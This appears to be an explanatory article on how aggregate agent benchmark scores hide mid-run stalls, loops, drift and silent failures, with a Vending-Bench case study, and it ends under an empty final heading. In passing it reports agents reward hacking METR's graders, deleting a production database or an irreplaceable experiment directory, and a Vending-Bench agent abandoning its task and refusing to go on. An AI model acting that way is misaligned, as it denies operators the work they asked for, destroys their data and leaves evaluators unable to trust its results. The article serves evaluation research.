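# How aggregate scores hide mid-run breakdowns in long-running AI agents

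## Long-running agents and how they are scored

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, until it finishes or something stops it. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, companies use them to serve customers and manage databases, and AI laboratories use them to run experiments. Their jobs can last from seconds to hours. Evaluators compare agents by giving them tasks and computing an aggregate score, a single number that summarizes one whole run or many runs, such as the percentage of tasks solved. Most aggregate scores depend only on the state of the task when the agent stopped, so an agent can score well even if it stalled, repeated itself or damaged something along the way. A breakdown is a stretch of a run in which the agent stops advancing the task or harms it, even if it later recovers.

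### Steps, runs and logs

Suppose a shop's nightly sales report shows a total that is too high, and the owner asks an agent to find and fix the error. The agent lists the files and opens the script that builds the report. It runs the script on last night's data and gets the same wrong total. It then compares the output with the table of orders and finds that the script counts refunds as sales. It changes one line, runs the script again, gets the right total and reports that the job is done.

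Each turn of this loop is a step, which includes the model's reasoning, the action it takes and what the computer returns. A run is one whole attempt at the task. A second run from a fresh copy of the files may go quite differently, because language models generate text partly at random. The log is the ordered, time-stamped record of a run's steps, which researchers also call a trajectory, trace or transcript.

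A language model on its own only produces text. The software that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and stopping rules is called the scaffold. The same model can perform better or worse in a different scaffold, so a score measures the two together. A benchmark adds an evaluation harness, which hosts the agent's workspace, tracks its calls to the model and runs the grading. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes runs that range from a handful of tool calls to thousands of steps. A run ends when the agent judges that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A grader then examines what the agent has submitted. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, a comparison with a known answer or another language model.

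For the sales report, the grader might run the repaired script on a month of orders the agent has never seen. It can then score the run without opening the log, giving 1 if the totals are right and 0 if they are wrong.

### How long agents work unattended

The best-known figure about agents and long tasks is the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes for each model it tests. This is the length of task, in the hours a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR stresses that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

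*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reports how much clock time its coding agent, Claude Code, spends working before it stops, whether because it has finished, has a question or the user has interrupted it. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and then fell somewhat. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of the same period, was nearly five hours. The two results are compatible because METR measures the time humans need for self-contained test tasks, while Anthropic measured the agent's running time in real sessions where users interrupted it.

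Those sessions are almost a year old, and all of them were interactive. More recent figures from OpenAI point to far more machine work, although they do not time single runs either. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was still below the humans' total working time. With an eight-hour workday, 3.1 agent-workdays is roughly 25 hours of agent time. Researchers increasingly run several agents at once, so this does not mean that a typical run lasts a day.

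OpenAI also estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help and, like METR, measures a task's length by how long it would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share finished without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

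Evidence on how long agents work unattended is patchier than headlines about day-long agents suggest. Most stretches of work in an interactive coding tool are short, though a few last most of an hour, and some benchmarks now allow an agent twelve hours or more on one task. The long stretches matter most here because nobody may be watching to stop them. Anthropic's automatic classification attributed 17% of user interruptions of Claude Code to the agent being slow, hanging or excessive. A user at the keyboard can end such a stretch in a minute or two, but in an unattended run it continues until the agent changes course or a limit stops it.

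### What the usual scores compute

Four kinds of score cover most of what benchmarks publish. Take first the simple case in which a grader passes or fails each run, and write $y = 1$ for a pass and $y = 0$ for a failure. If evaluators run task $t$ a total of $K$ times, the success rate on that task is

$$\hat{p}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{t,k}$$

The average of $\hat{p}_t$ over all tasks is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a randomly drawn task succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this mean success rate as the dominant way to evaluate agents.

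A stricter score is pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k". It is the chance that the agent succeeds on all of $k$ attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then pass^k for that task is simply $p^k$. The notation invites confusion with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which is $1-(1-p)^k$. The difference is large. An agent that solves a task on 60% of attempts has a pass@5 of about 0.99 and a pass^5 of about 0.08. In practice evaluators do not know $p$, so they make $n$ runs, count the $c$ successes and compute the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

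$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With three successes in five runs, pass^2 is 3/10. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

The gap between pass@1 and pass^k is informative because very different agents can average near one half. METR reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at the mixed tasks, its pass@1 would be 0.5 and its pass^6 about 0.34, nearly all of it from the tasks it never fails. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would also have a pass@1 of 0.5, but its pass^6 would be under 0.02.

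pass^k is also sensitive to faults in the benchmark itself, because one failed run makes the whole set count as a failure. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks, which could not be detected from the scores alone, had led pass^5 to understate what leading agents could do by nearly 50%.

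Partial credit replaces the single pass or fail with a sum over parts of the task:

$$S = \sum_{j} w_j m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if part $j$ is correct when the run ends and 0 if it is not, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. For the sales report, the weights might be 0.3 for a script that runs without errors, 0.5 for a correct total and 0.2 for leaving older reports unchanged. An agent that gets the script and the total right but damages the older reports scores 0.8. Partial credit is more informative than a pass or fail, especially on long tasks that few agents complete. A grader could also record when each part first became correct, but the score would stay the same.

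Some tasks have better and worse results but no right answer, so evaluators tend to score them by a final quantity. Vending-Bench, for example, simulates a vending-machine business and measures success by the money the agent ends up with. If $B_i$ is the balance after step $i$ and the run has $N$ steps, the score is $B_N$. The log may contain every earlier balance, but the ranking doesn't use them separately.

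In all four cases, the grader reads the inputs to the score ($y$, $m_j$ or $B_N$) after the last step, so any other sequence of steps that leads to the same final state gets the same score. Adding more runs does not change this. For instance, Rabanser and colleagues propose measuring "outcome consistency" as the average of $(2\hat{p}_t-1)^2$ over tasks. It equals 1 for a task that the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for a task that it solves half the time. This is a good test of whether an agent is dependable from one run to the next, but it uses the same end-of-run results as pass@1. To compare the paths that agents take, Rabanser and colleagues had to add separate measures based on the sequences of actions.

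METR's time horizon aggregates results further still. METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, fits a curve relating success to how long the task takes a human, and reports the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. This reduces about a thousand runs, each with many steps, to a single number of hours.

### What the end state leaves open

Such a score doesn't show everything that can happen between an agent's first step and its last, and the people who rely on it may need to know what it leaves out.

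In the sales report example, one run might reach the corrected line in eight steps. Another might first spend forty steps reinstalling a software library that wasn't causing the problem, or overwrite the table of orders and restore it from a backup. Both score 1. Runs that score 0 vary at least as much. Kirgis and colleagues contrast a coding agent that fails because of a minor syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire Git branch (a line of saved work on a program). Both count equally as failures in a pass rate, as do an agent that declined the task and one that was still making progress when the time limit arrived.

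Even a genuine success can hide problems that occurred during the run. OpenAI found that over the preceding six months, more than half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Presumably some of these interventions were ordinary steering and others rescued the agent from a dead end. A success rate that counts all of these tasks doesn't distinguish between them.

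Kirgis and colleagues point out that benchmark scores influence decisions about release, funding and deployment. A buyer who inspects every result and pays only for good ones may need little beyond pass@1, but one who intends to let an agent work unsupervised on live data needs to know what it does during the run. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

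Developers can't tell from a score of 0 what to repair. In work that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks on some benchmarks, and adding missing tools often raised performance by more than about ten percentage points. A developer who saw only the pass rate could easily have blamed the model for a fault in the scaffold.

Safety evaluators face the hardest version of this scoring problem, because they have to decide whether a good result was legitimate. METR checks its runs for "reward hacks", in which the agent satisfies the grader without doing the task as intended. Software flags suspicious runs, and human reviewers examine them. According to eWeek's July 2026 report on the evaluation, METR made two estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs in June 2026. The estimate was 11.3 hours if the runs METR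 classed as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test.

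## Stalls, loops and silent failures told apart

A log holds much of what a final score leaves out, but its readers need to know what counts as a breakdown, which can be hard to judge. An agent that runs the same command five times may be stuck, or it may be checking on a job that takes an hour. Researchers also define the same terms differently, so a run can count as a silent failure in one study and an ordinary success in another.

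### Waiting and stalling

A stall is a breakdown in which the agent does no useful work even though some is available. The second condition matters because an idle agent may be right to wait. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026) built *SentinelBench*, a set of 100 tasks in which an agent watches a simulated website, such as an inbox or a share-trading page, and responds when something happens. They point out that reloading a page doesn't make concert tickets go on sale sooner. In 20 of the tasks the awaited event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still working or watching when the simulation ends.

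An agent that runs a vending-machine business might order more drinks and then wait until the next day. Waiting is right if the machine is empty, the delivery is due the next day and there is nothing else to do. It is a stall if there are snacks in storage and empty slots in the machine, or if the drinks arrived that morning and the agent hasn't checked. The log could show the same "wait until tomorrow" action in each case, so nobody can classify the action without knowing the state of the business.

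The opposite mistake is to stop waiting too early. *Vending-Bench* (2025) reports that failures typically began when an agent misread its situation, for example by believing an order had already arrived. The agent then went off on tangents or abandoned the task.

A stall can also happen within a single step. If an agent starts a command that never returns, the log may show one three-hour step, and counting steps won't reveal the problem. In *Learning to Wait*, She, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the gap between starting an action and its completion, and have agents predict how long to wait. These predictions offer a rough test for stalls. An agent that expects a job to take ten minutes but doesn't check it for three hours has probably been stalling for most of that time.

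### Retries, polling and loops

Every agent runs in a loop in the programmer's sense. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how this loop can run forever if no effective turn limit, timeout or budget covers it. When "loop" refers to a breakdown, it means more narrowly that the agent repeats actions that no longer change anything relevant. This can happen well within a step limit.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give an exact rule. Let $a_t$ be the agent's tool call at step $t$, $o_t$ the result, and $\kappa$ a function that removes differences in formatting. Each step then has a signature

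$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t),\, o_t)$$

and step $t$ is a "looping action" if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier step $i$. In one of their runs, an agent was counting clusters of servers on a grid. It searched three times for an unvisited server without marking the one it had found as visited, and got the same coordinates each time. The second and third searches are looping actions.

This rule needs no human judgement, and it handles some retries well. If a web page times out and then loads on the second attempt, the result has changed, so the retry doesn't count as a loop. But if the second attempt also times out, it does count, although trying twice is sensible. Polling, in which an agent checks at intervals whether a job has finished, causes a similar problem. Every check that returns "still pending" after the first counts as a looping action, even though the agent learns each time that the job is still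 unfinished. If the replies include the time of day, no two results match, so none of the checks counts. The rule also compares each step with the whole run so far. If an agent edits a script, reruns the tests and gets the same failure message as before, the rule therefore counts the rerun as a loop, even though the agent has learned that the edit didn't help.

Loop-detection rules can classify the same run differently. Suppose an agent checks on a job four times in a row and gets "pending" three times, then "finished". Chen and colleagues would count the second and third checks as looping actions. They report that OpenHands, a platform for running agents, flags an agent as stuck only when the same action returns the same result four times in a row, so it would not flag this run. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) stopped any run in which the agent made the same call with the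 same arguments three times within six steps, whatever the result. Their software would have ended this run before the agent saw "finished". A better test is whether the answer could have changed since the last check, and whether the agent had anything more useful to do.

Polling that isn't a loop can still be wasteful. *The Agent Board* (2026), which describes a shared task board for agents, compares two ways of waiting for a time $T$. An agent that checks at intervals of $p$ uses $T/p$ turns. One that posts what it is waiting for and sleeps until the board wakes it uses two turns, however long the wait. Over six hours with a check every five minutes, that is 72 turns against 2. Maldaner and colleagues also saw the difference in practice when they stretched their tasks to 40 minutes. GPT-5.4 agents that slept for fixed periods cost $4.65, against $0.48 for agents that could wait for a change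 on the page, and completed fewer tasks (56% against 69%).

### Hidden cycles and drift

Exact matching misses a loop as soon as the agent changes its wording. An agent might search for "refund rules", then "how refunds are recorded", then "treatment of returned orders", and read the same guidance three times. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) call this a hidden cycle, because it consumes resources without producing progress or an explicit error. In a productive cycle, by contrast, the agent uses the same tool repeatedly but gets further each time. When they labelled the runs of a stock-market assistant by hand, they classed an unnecessary step as redundant. They labelled a run as a bad cycle only if the agent kept regenerating information it already had, or repeated itself until it hit the software's recursion limit.

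Similar wording doesn't prove that the work is the same, either. George and colleagues also compared outputs with a numerical measure of text similarity, and it wrongly flagged many healthy runs. The main cause was share-price histories, which looked alike as text even when two companies' prices differed substantially. A cycle is hidden when the wording changes but the agent's knowledge and the state of the task stay the same.

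In drift, the agent's actions have effects but no longer serve the task. The agent repairing the sales report would be drifting if it left the error alone and began to tidy the script's layout. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines drift similarly, as moving away from the task's objective onto irrelevant actions. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as choosing irrelevant tools or helper agents, but measures it as departure from a path that experts wrote down for each request. An agent that found another good path would then count as drifting, so it is safer to judge drift against the task's goal than against an expected path.

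### Exploration and meltdown

An agent that jumps between tools may be exploring an unfamiliar problem or may have lost its way. Khanal and colleagues call the second case a meltdown. They define it as a change from coherent (if mistaken) work to incoherent behaviour, such as repeating the same calls, contradicting earlier observations or inventing tool results. To find the step where it begins, they look at the last five tool calls and compute the entropy

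$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of those calls that went to tool $i$. $H$ is 0 bits if all five calls used one tool and about 2.32 bits if they used five different ones. The meltdown begins at the first step where $H$ exceeds a threshold and has risen by more than a set amount, $\delta$, since five steps earlier. The second condition is there to protect exploration, on the theory that exploration produces steady variety and a meltdown produces a spike.

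The calibrated values weaken that protection. The threshold came out at 1.711 bits and $\delta$ at zero. Five calls can exceed this threshold only if they use at least four different tools, and with $\delta$ at zero, any rise in entropy satisfies the second condition. In the successful repair of the sales report, if the agent lists the files, opens the script, runs it, opens the table of orders and edits a line, it has used four tools in five calls and $H$ is 1.92 bits. This sensible sequence would count as a meltdown if the previous five calls had been less varied. The test also misses an agent stuck on a single tool, because its entropy is zero, although repeating the same calls is one of the symptoms in the definition.

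This may help explain why the two models with the best partial-credit scores on the longest tasks were also the ones the test flagged most often. Khanal and colleagues suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control. That may be right, but agents working normally with a wide range of tools would produce the same pattern.

A more direct way to tell exploration from aimless switching is to check whether the agent has narrowed anything down. An agent that opens four files and can then rule out three has made progress, even though it hasn't changed anything yet. After aimless switching, it would still have the same open questions.

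*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) uses "meltdown" differently, to mean unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to a harmless error, such as a missing file. An agent can behave this way while remaining coherent, so the two kinds of meltdown need separate counts.

### Three meanings of silent failure

The definitions differ most on silent failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) define it as a run that misses the goal without an error or crash. Rahman and colleagues define it as a run that doesn't solve the task but ends on a step labelled correct. They label a step incorrect only if it meets three conditions: the agent commits to a decision rather than just reading something, the decision is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and it leads away from any path that could still solve the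 task. They judge the agent's reasoning and action but not the computer's response.

Pathak and colleagues list five kinds of silent failure: drift, cycles, missing details in the final output, tool failures, and failures to pass the right context to another agent or tool. They label runs more crudely, marking a run as anomalous if it departs from the expected path, uses any agent or tool more than once, or contains a recorded error. They don't check for missing details, and they include errors that anyone could see.

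Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to correct the script and email the accountant the new total with a list of refunds. The expected path is to open the script, edit it, run it and send the email. The agent takes exactly those four steps but leaves the list of refunds out of the email. The first row of the table applies each definition to this run, and the other rows change one detail at a time.

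| What happens | Rahman and colleagues | Naagarajan and Streif | Pathak and colleagues (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email lacks the list of refunds, and the agent stops | No: the last step is a mistake | Silent failure | No: expected path, no repeats, no errors |
| The same, but the agent then checks that the email went out | Silent failure: the last step is sound | Silent failure | Silent failure: an unexpected step |
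| The agent runs the script before and after the edit and sends a complete email | No: the task is solved | No: the goal is met | Silent failure: a tool used twice |
| The email is complete, but the mail server rejects it and the run ends | Silent failure, if the agent's call was sound | No: there is an error | Silent failure: a recorded error |

The second run differs from the first only in a harmless check at the end, yet that check changes two of the three verdicts. The third run is a complete success. Naagarajan and Streif's definition seems the most useful for comparing agents, because it doesn't depend on the agent's route or its last action. It is a little loose about errors, though. In one of their examples, the shop's system replied "order not found" partway through, and they separately analyse a "truly silent" group of runs with no tool errors. A published rate of silent failure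 means very little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

### Omissions and harmful actions

Naagarajan and Streif divide silent failures by whether the agent could still have reached the goal. In an omission, the agent stops while the goal is still reachable. In one of their simulated customer-service runs, an airline agent looked up a customer's details and politely transferred the case to a human without changing the reservation. A harmful action is a step that makes the goal unreachable.

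Replay can distinguish harmful actions from omissions. The first step is to apply a known correct set of actions to a fresh database and record the result. The next is to look for the earliest change by the agent after which those same actions no longer lead to that result. That change is the harmful action. If there is no such change, the failure is an omission and is marked at the point where the agent gave up.

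Not every wrong action is harmful in this sense. In the "order not found" run, the agent tried to exchange items using an order number it had made up. The system rejected the request, so the exchange presumably remained possible. The test can be too strict. If an agent books the wrong flight, the standard solution may no longer produce the right database because it doesn't include a cancellation, but the agent might still be able to cancel and start again. So "unreachable" here means unreachable by the standard solution.

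The test also doesn't cover damage outside the task. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and made room by deleting a large directory, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The grader scored the run as solved, so a classification that starts from failed runs would never include it.

### Onset and recovery

Some breakdowns begin at an identifiable step, such as the deletion of a directory, while others develop gradually. An agent asked to speed up the sales report might try one small improvement after another, each reasonable on its own, until it runs out of steps. Rahman and colleagues found many failed runs in which annotators could not identify a first mistake, and they call these failures diffuse. The boundary depends partly on the annotator, since a stricter one might count the tenth small improvement as a mistake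 because the agent should have changed its plan by then. To say when a gradual breakdown began, someone has to decide how much lost time is too much.

Studies also disagree about what counts as recovery, the return to useful work after a breakdown. For Chen and colleagues, an agent recovers from a loop when it first takes a different action that isn't itself a repeat, even if the run later fails. Rahman and colleagues count a recovery only if the agent finally solves the task. Suppose an agent loops for forty steps, works well for another twenty and then hits the step limit before solving the task. Only Chen and colleagues would count that as a recovery. But Rahman and colleagues' definition includes an agent that makes a mistake, never notices it and passes anyway, even though it repaired nothing.

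The stricter definition bases the recovery rate on final outcomes, which makes it the success rate among runs that contained a mistake. That rate can't show how long the breakdown lasted or whether the agent did anything to fix it.

### Progress depends on the task

All of these distinctions rely on an idea of progress. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "stagnation" for an agent that keeps running without getting closer to its goal. It suggests choosing a progress measure for each task, such as the number of tests passed, lines of code changed or subtasks completed, and declaring stagnation if the measure doesn't improve for a set number of steps.

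This is sensible advice, but its success depends mostly on the choice of measure. The number of tests passed stays flat while an agent reads the sales script and finds out why the total is wrong, although that work may be the most valuable part of the run. The number of lines changed would rise throughout a long bout of pointless tidying. In Maldaner and colleagues' 20 tasks without an event, no measure of completed work should change at all. Naagarajan and Streif note that some customer-service tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end with the same polite transfer to a human as a run that failed by omission. Task writers therefore have to specify what counts as progress, and how long the agent may reasonably go without it, before anyone can call a quiet stretch of the log a stall.

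## How a total or an average erases a breakdown

If a task writer has defined progress and the log records how much an agent makes each day, every run yields a series of numbers in which a stall appears as a row of zeros. Evaluators turn these series into scores in four common ways: they keep only the end state, add up progress over time, average over runs, or average over tasks. All four discard timing, and most published scores combine at least two of them.

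### Three agents with the same total

Three hypothetical agents each run a small business for 100 days. Agent A earns 20 dollars every day. Agent B earns 50 dollars a day for 40 days and nothing after that. Agent C earns 25 dollars a day except on days 21–25, 41–45, 61–65 and 81–85, when it stalls and earns nothing. A's total is 100 × 20, B's is 40 × 50 and C's is 80 × 25, so each has earned 2,000 dollars, or 20 a day on average, although their prospects are very different.

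| Agent | Total for days 1–100 | Day 101, if the pattern continues | Days 101–200, if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
| B | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2,000 | 0, because the next stall is due | 1,875 |

C is the hardest to forecast. Its stalls began every 20 days from day 21, so a regular cause, such as a notes file that keeps filling up, would start the next one on day 101. But with only four stalls, the spacing could be chance. If C idles at random on one day in five, its expected earnings on day 101 are 0.8 × 25 = 20 dollars, the same as A's. The daily figures can't show which explanation is right, but the owner can use them to choose which days of the log to read. They also give the owner a reason to check B again, because if it stopped when a password expired on day 40, a new password might make it the best earner of the three.

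The totals also depend on when the test ends. If it had ended on day 40, B would have led with 2,000 dollars, against 875 for C and 800 for A.

### Four operations that discard timing

Keeping only the end state is the crudest of the four operations. An inspector who visits C on day 100 finds 2,000 dollars and a working agent, because its last stall ended two weeks earlier. Scores based on the furthest point an agent reached have the same weakness. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, OpenAI's model got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour Minecraft test. After a monster blew the agent up, it spent several hours farming potatoes. The furthest point it reached would have been the same without those hours, unless it had used them to get further.

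Adding up over time discards the order of the days. If $x_i$ is what an agent earns on day $i$, its total over $N$ days is the sum of the $x_i$, and for any reordering $\pi$ of the days

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{\pi(i)}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i$$

because the order of the terms makes no difference to a sum. B's 40 earning days could fall anywhere among the 100. There are about $1.4\times 10^{28}$ ways to place them, from a business that collapses on day 41 to one that earns nothing until day 61 and then thrives, and all of them add up to 2,000. Yearly uptime figures for websites hide outages in the same way.

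For money, the end state and the sum are the same thing. If $B_i$ is the balance after day $i$, then

$$B_N = B_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(B_i - B_{i-1}\right)$$

A final bank balance is the starting balance plus the sum of each day's gains and losses. In a real business, the order of those gains and losses matters because early losses can leave the agent unable to afford stock. The final balance includes the effect of such a setback but doesn't show when it happened.

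Averaging over runs can hide breakdowns even when evaluators keep the daily figures. Suppose an agent earns 25 dollars a day except during one 20-day stall in each run, when it earns nothing. In five runs, the stalls fall on days 1–20, 21–40, 41–60, 61–80 and 81–100. On any given day, four runs earn 25 dollars and one earns nothing, so the average is 20. The averaged curve is flat and identical to Agent A's, although every run earned nothing for a fifth of its days.

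An averaged curve can also show a pattern that no run had. If five runs each earn 50 dollars a day and then stop earning for good, after 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 days, their average daily earnings fall in steps of 10 dollars between day 20 and day 60. That looks like an agent slowly getting worse, so a developer might look for a cause of gradual decline, although every run stopped earning from one day to the next.

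Averaging over tasks mixes runs of different lengths. Suppose a benchmark has 90 tasks of about ten steps and 10 tasks of about a thousand. An agent that solves every short task but always breaks down around step 300 of a long one scores 90%. An agent that fails one task in ten at random, regardless of length, also scores 90%, but only this second agent would be useful for long jobs. Averaging the curves doesn't help much, because the short tasks have no step 300. METR's time horizon keeps part of this information because it relates success to task length, but it doesn't show where in a run the agent went wrong.

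### The Vending-Bench experiment

*Vending-Bench*, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in February 2025, is a useful historical case because it gives figures on timing alongside the averages. Its models are long out of date, but averages can still hide breakdowns in the same way.

The agent runs one simulated vending machine with twelve slots. It starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for popular products and for wholesalers, and orders stock by email. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, using information about real suppliers, and the goods arrive a few days later. For physical jobs, the agent instructs a second agent, which fills the machine, collects the cash and sets prices. A formula calculates each day's sales from the price, the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer. Each use of a tool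 moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

Each of these jobs is simple, but doing them again and again is hard. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took 5 to 10 hours of real time and used about 25 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can save notes and look them up.

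Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and averaged the main score, net worth at the end of the run. Net worth was cash in hand, plus cash still in the machine, plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. They also recorded when each agent stopped selling (last column).

| Model | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold | Share of run until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
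| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 0 | 82.2% |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 0 | 80.3% |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 344 | 100.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 0 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 | 65 | 73.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 89 | 0 | 42.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 | 0 | 12.9% |
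| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 104 | 0 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 | 108 | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 118 | 118 | 15.8% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini had nearly the same net worth, $594 and $582. But on average, Gemini's sales stopped less than halfway through the run, while GPT-4o mini kept selling for almost three-quarters of it. GPT-4o mini sold more units than the human did, but at prices too low to make much money. The net worth figures don't show that Gemini needed to keep going and GPT-4o mini needed better pricing.

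Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean of $2,217.93 combines two very different kinds of run. Its net worth grew in only three of the five. The other two ended between $476 and $500, so the three with growth must have averaged about $3,375. Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a mean of about $572, is a more extreme case. Four of its runs failed within days without a sale. If they also ended between $476 and $500, the fifth must have ended between $860 and $955, and the mean matches neither outcome.

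In its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and still ended with $476, more than the average result of four other models. One of them, GPT-4o, sold at least 108 units in every run. An idle agent pays a $2 daily fee but no penalty for missed sales, so a stall barely lowers its score. In a separate test, Backlund and Petersson removed the fee for GPT-4o mini. Sales didn't rise, and the agent seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. Without the fee, an agent that waited the entire run would have kept its whole $500.

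### The best and worst runs

In Sonnet's best run, the agent tracked how many units of each product were left, how fast they sold and which sold best. It noticed that sales rose at weekends, a pattern built into the simulation. Each day it checked its balance and wrote a summary in its notes. When stock ran low, it emailed a supplier, had the second agent refill the machine and asked how that had gone. But even in this run, the agent kept ordering new goods when the machine ran low instead of using those it already had in storage. The unused stock piled up, and its value was included in net worth.

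Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent believed that an order had arrived before it had, and told the second agent to stock goods that weren't there. It then searched for a support team that didn't exist and announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of the account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cyber crime. Prompted to carry on, it replied in message 391 of 1,076 that the business was dead and that no mission could continue. The later published excerpts contain only more refusals and, finally, an empty reply. By its own count the agent had $476 left, which matches Sonnet's minimum in the table.

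The worst run of o3-mini began with much the same mistake. The agent assumed that goods in transit had arrived, then went looking for someone to resolve the problem. Later it began to write that it would move on to the next day instead of making the tool call to do so. This continued for about 1,300 messages, roughly two-thirds of the run.

o3-mini's best run is more instructive about scoring. There were stretches in which the agent simply waited for the next day, without restocking or writing to suppliers. Across its runs, long periods with very little tool use coincided with a fall in net worth at around day 150. The idle stretches look like stalls, and yet some of them occurred in the run with o3-mini's highest score.

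Most of the failures came from an agent's mistaken belief that its goods had arrived. A confirmation email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods were in storage, although they could arrive later in the day. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting for the arrival email or checking the storage again. A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed from the date of an email that the goods had arrived only after it had tried to stock them, and it went on to make some sales. Its final net worth would have looked much the same if it had sold slowly throughout.

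### Whether full memory explains the breakdowns

Backlund and Petersson argue that the agents did not break down because their context windows, the text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. If growing input were the cause, performance should fall while the window is filling, but Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after its 30,000-token memory was full. Agents with a 10,000-token memory also deteriorated, and those with 60,000 did worse than those with less. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

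That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its memory was full. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's reported mean and minimum are also identical, which suggests its figures come from a single run.

A correlation of 0.81 wouldn't prove that full memory causes breakdowns. A model that uses more messages per simulated day fills its memory in fewer days and also reaches the 2,000-message cap in fewer days, so the two dates would tend to be correlated anyway. Both dates are also averages over runs. Finding out whether agents tend to break down soon after their memory fills up would require comparing the two dates within each run. Sonnet's 51-day gap and the failures with smaller memories are still good reasons to doubt that input length fully explains the breakdowns.

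### How far the results can be trusted

Five runs per model is a small sample when a single run can multiply the average. The human baseline is weaker still. One person did the task once, for five hours, so their worst result is also their average. Backlund and Petersson expect people to vary much less than the models, and the participant thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they tried, but nobody tested either prediction.

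The message cap also meant that runs covered different numbers of simulated days. The longest, by o3-mini, reached day 222, while Sonnet's shortest ended around day 18, so fewer runs contribute to the later points on an averaged chart. Average tool use appears to decline over time for both models. Backlund and Petersson attribute most of this to runs dropping out, but o3-mini's idle stretches were real, and a reader can't separate the two effects from the averaged curve.

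The column on when sales stopped also has gaps, because it records only the end of selling. Agent C was still earning on day 100, so it would show no stop.

### Vending-Bench 2 and current scores

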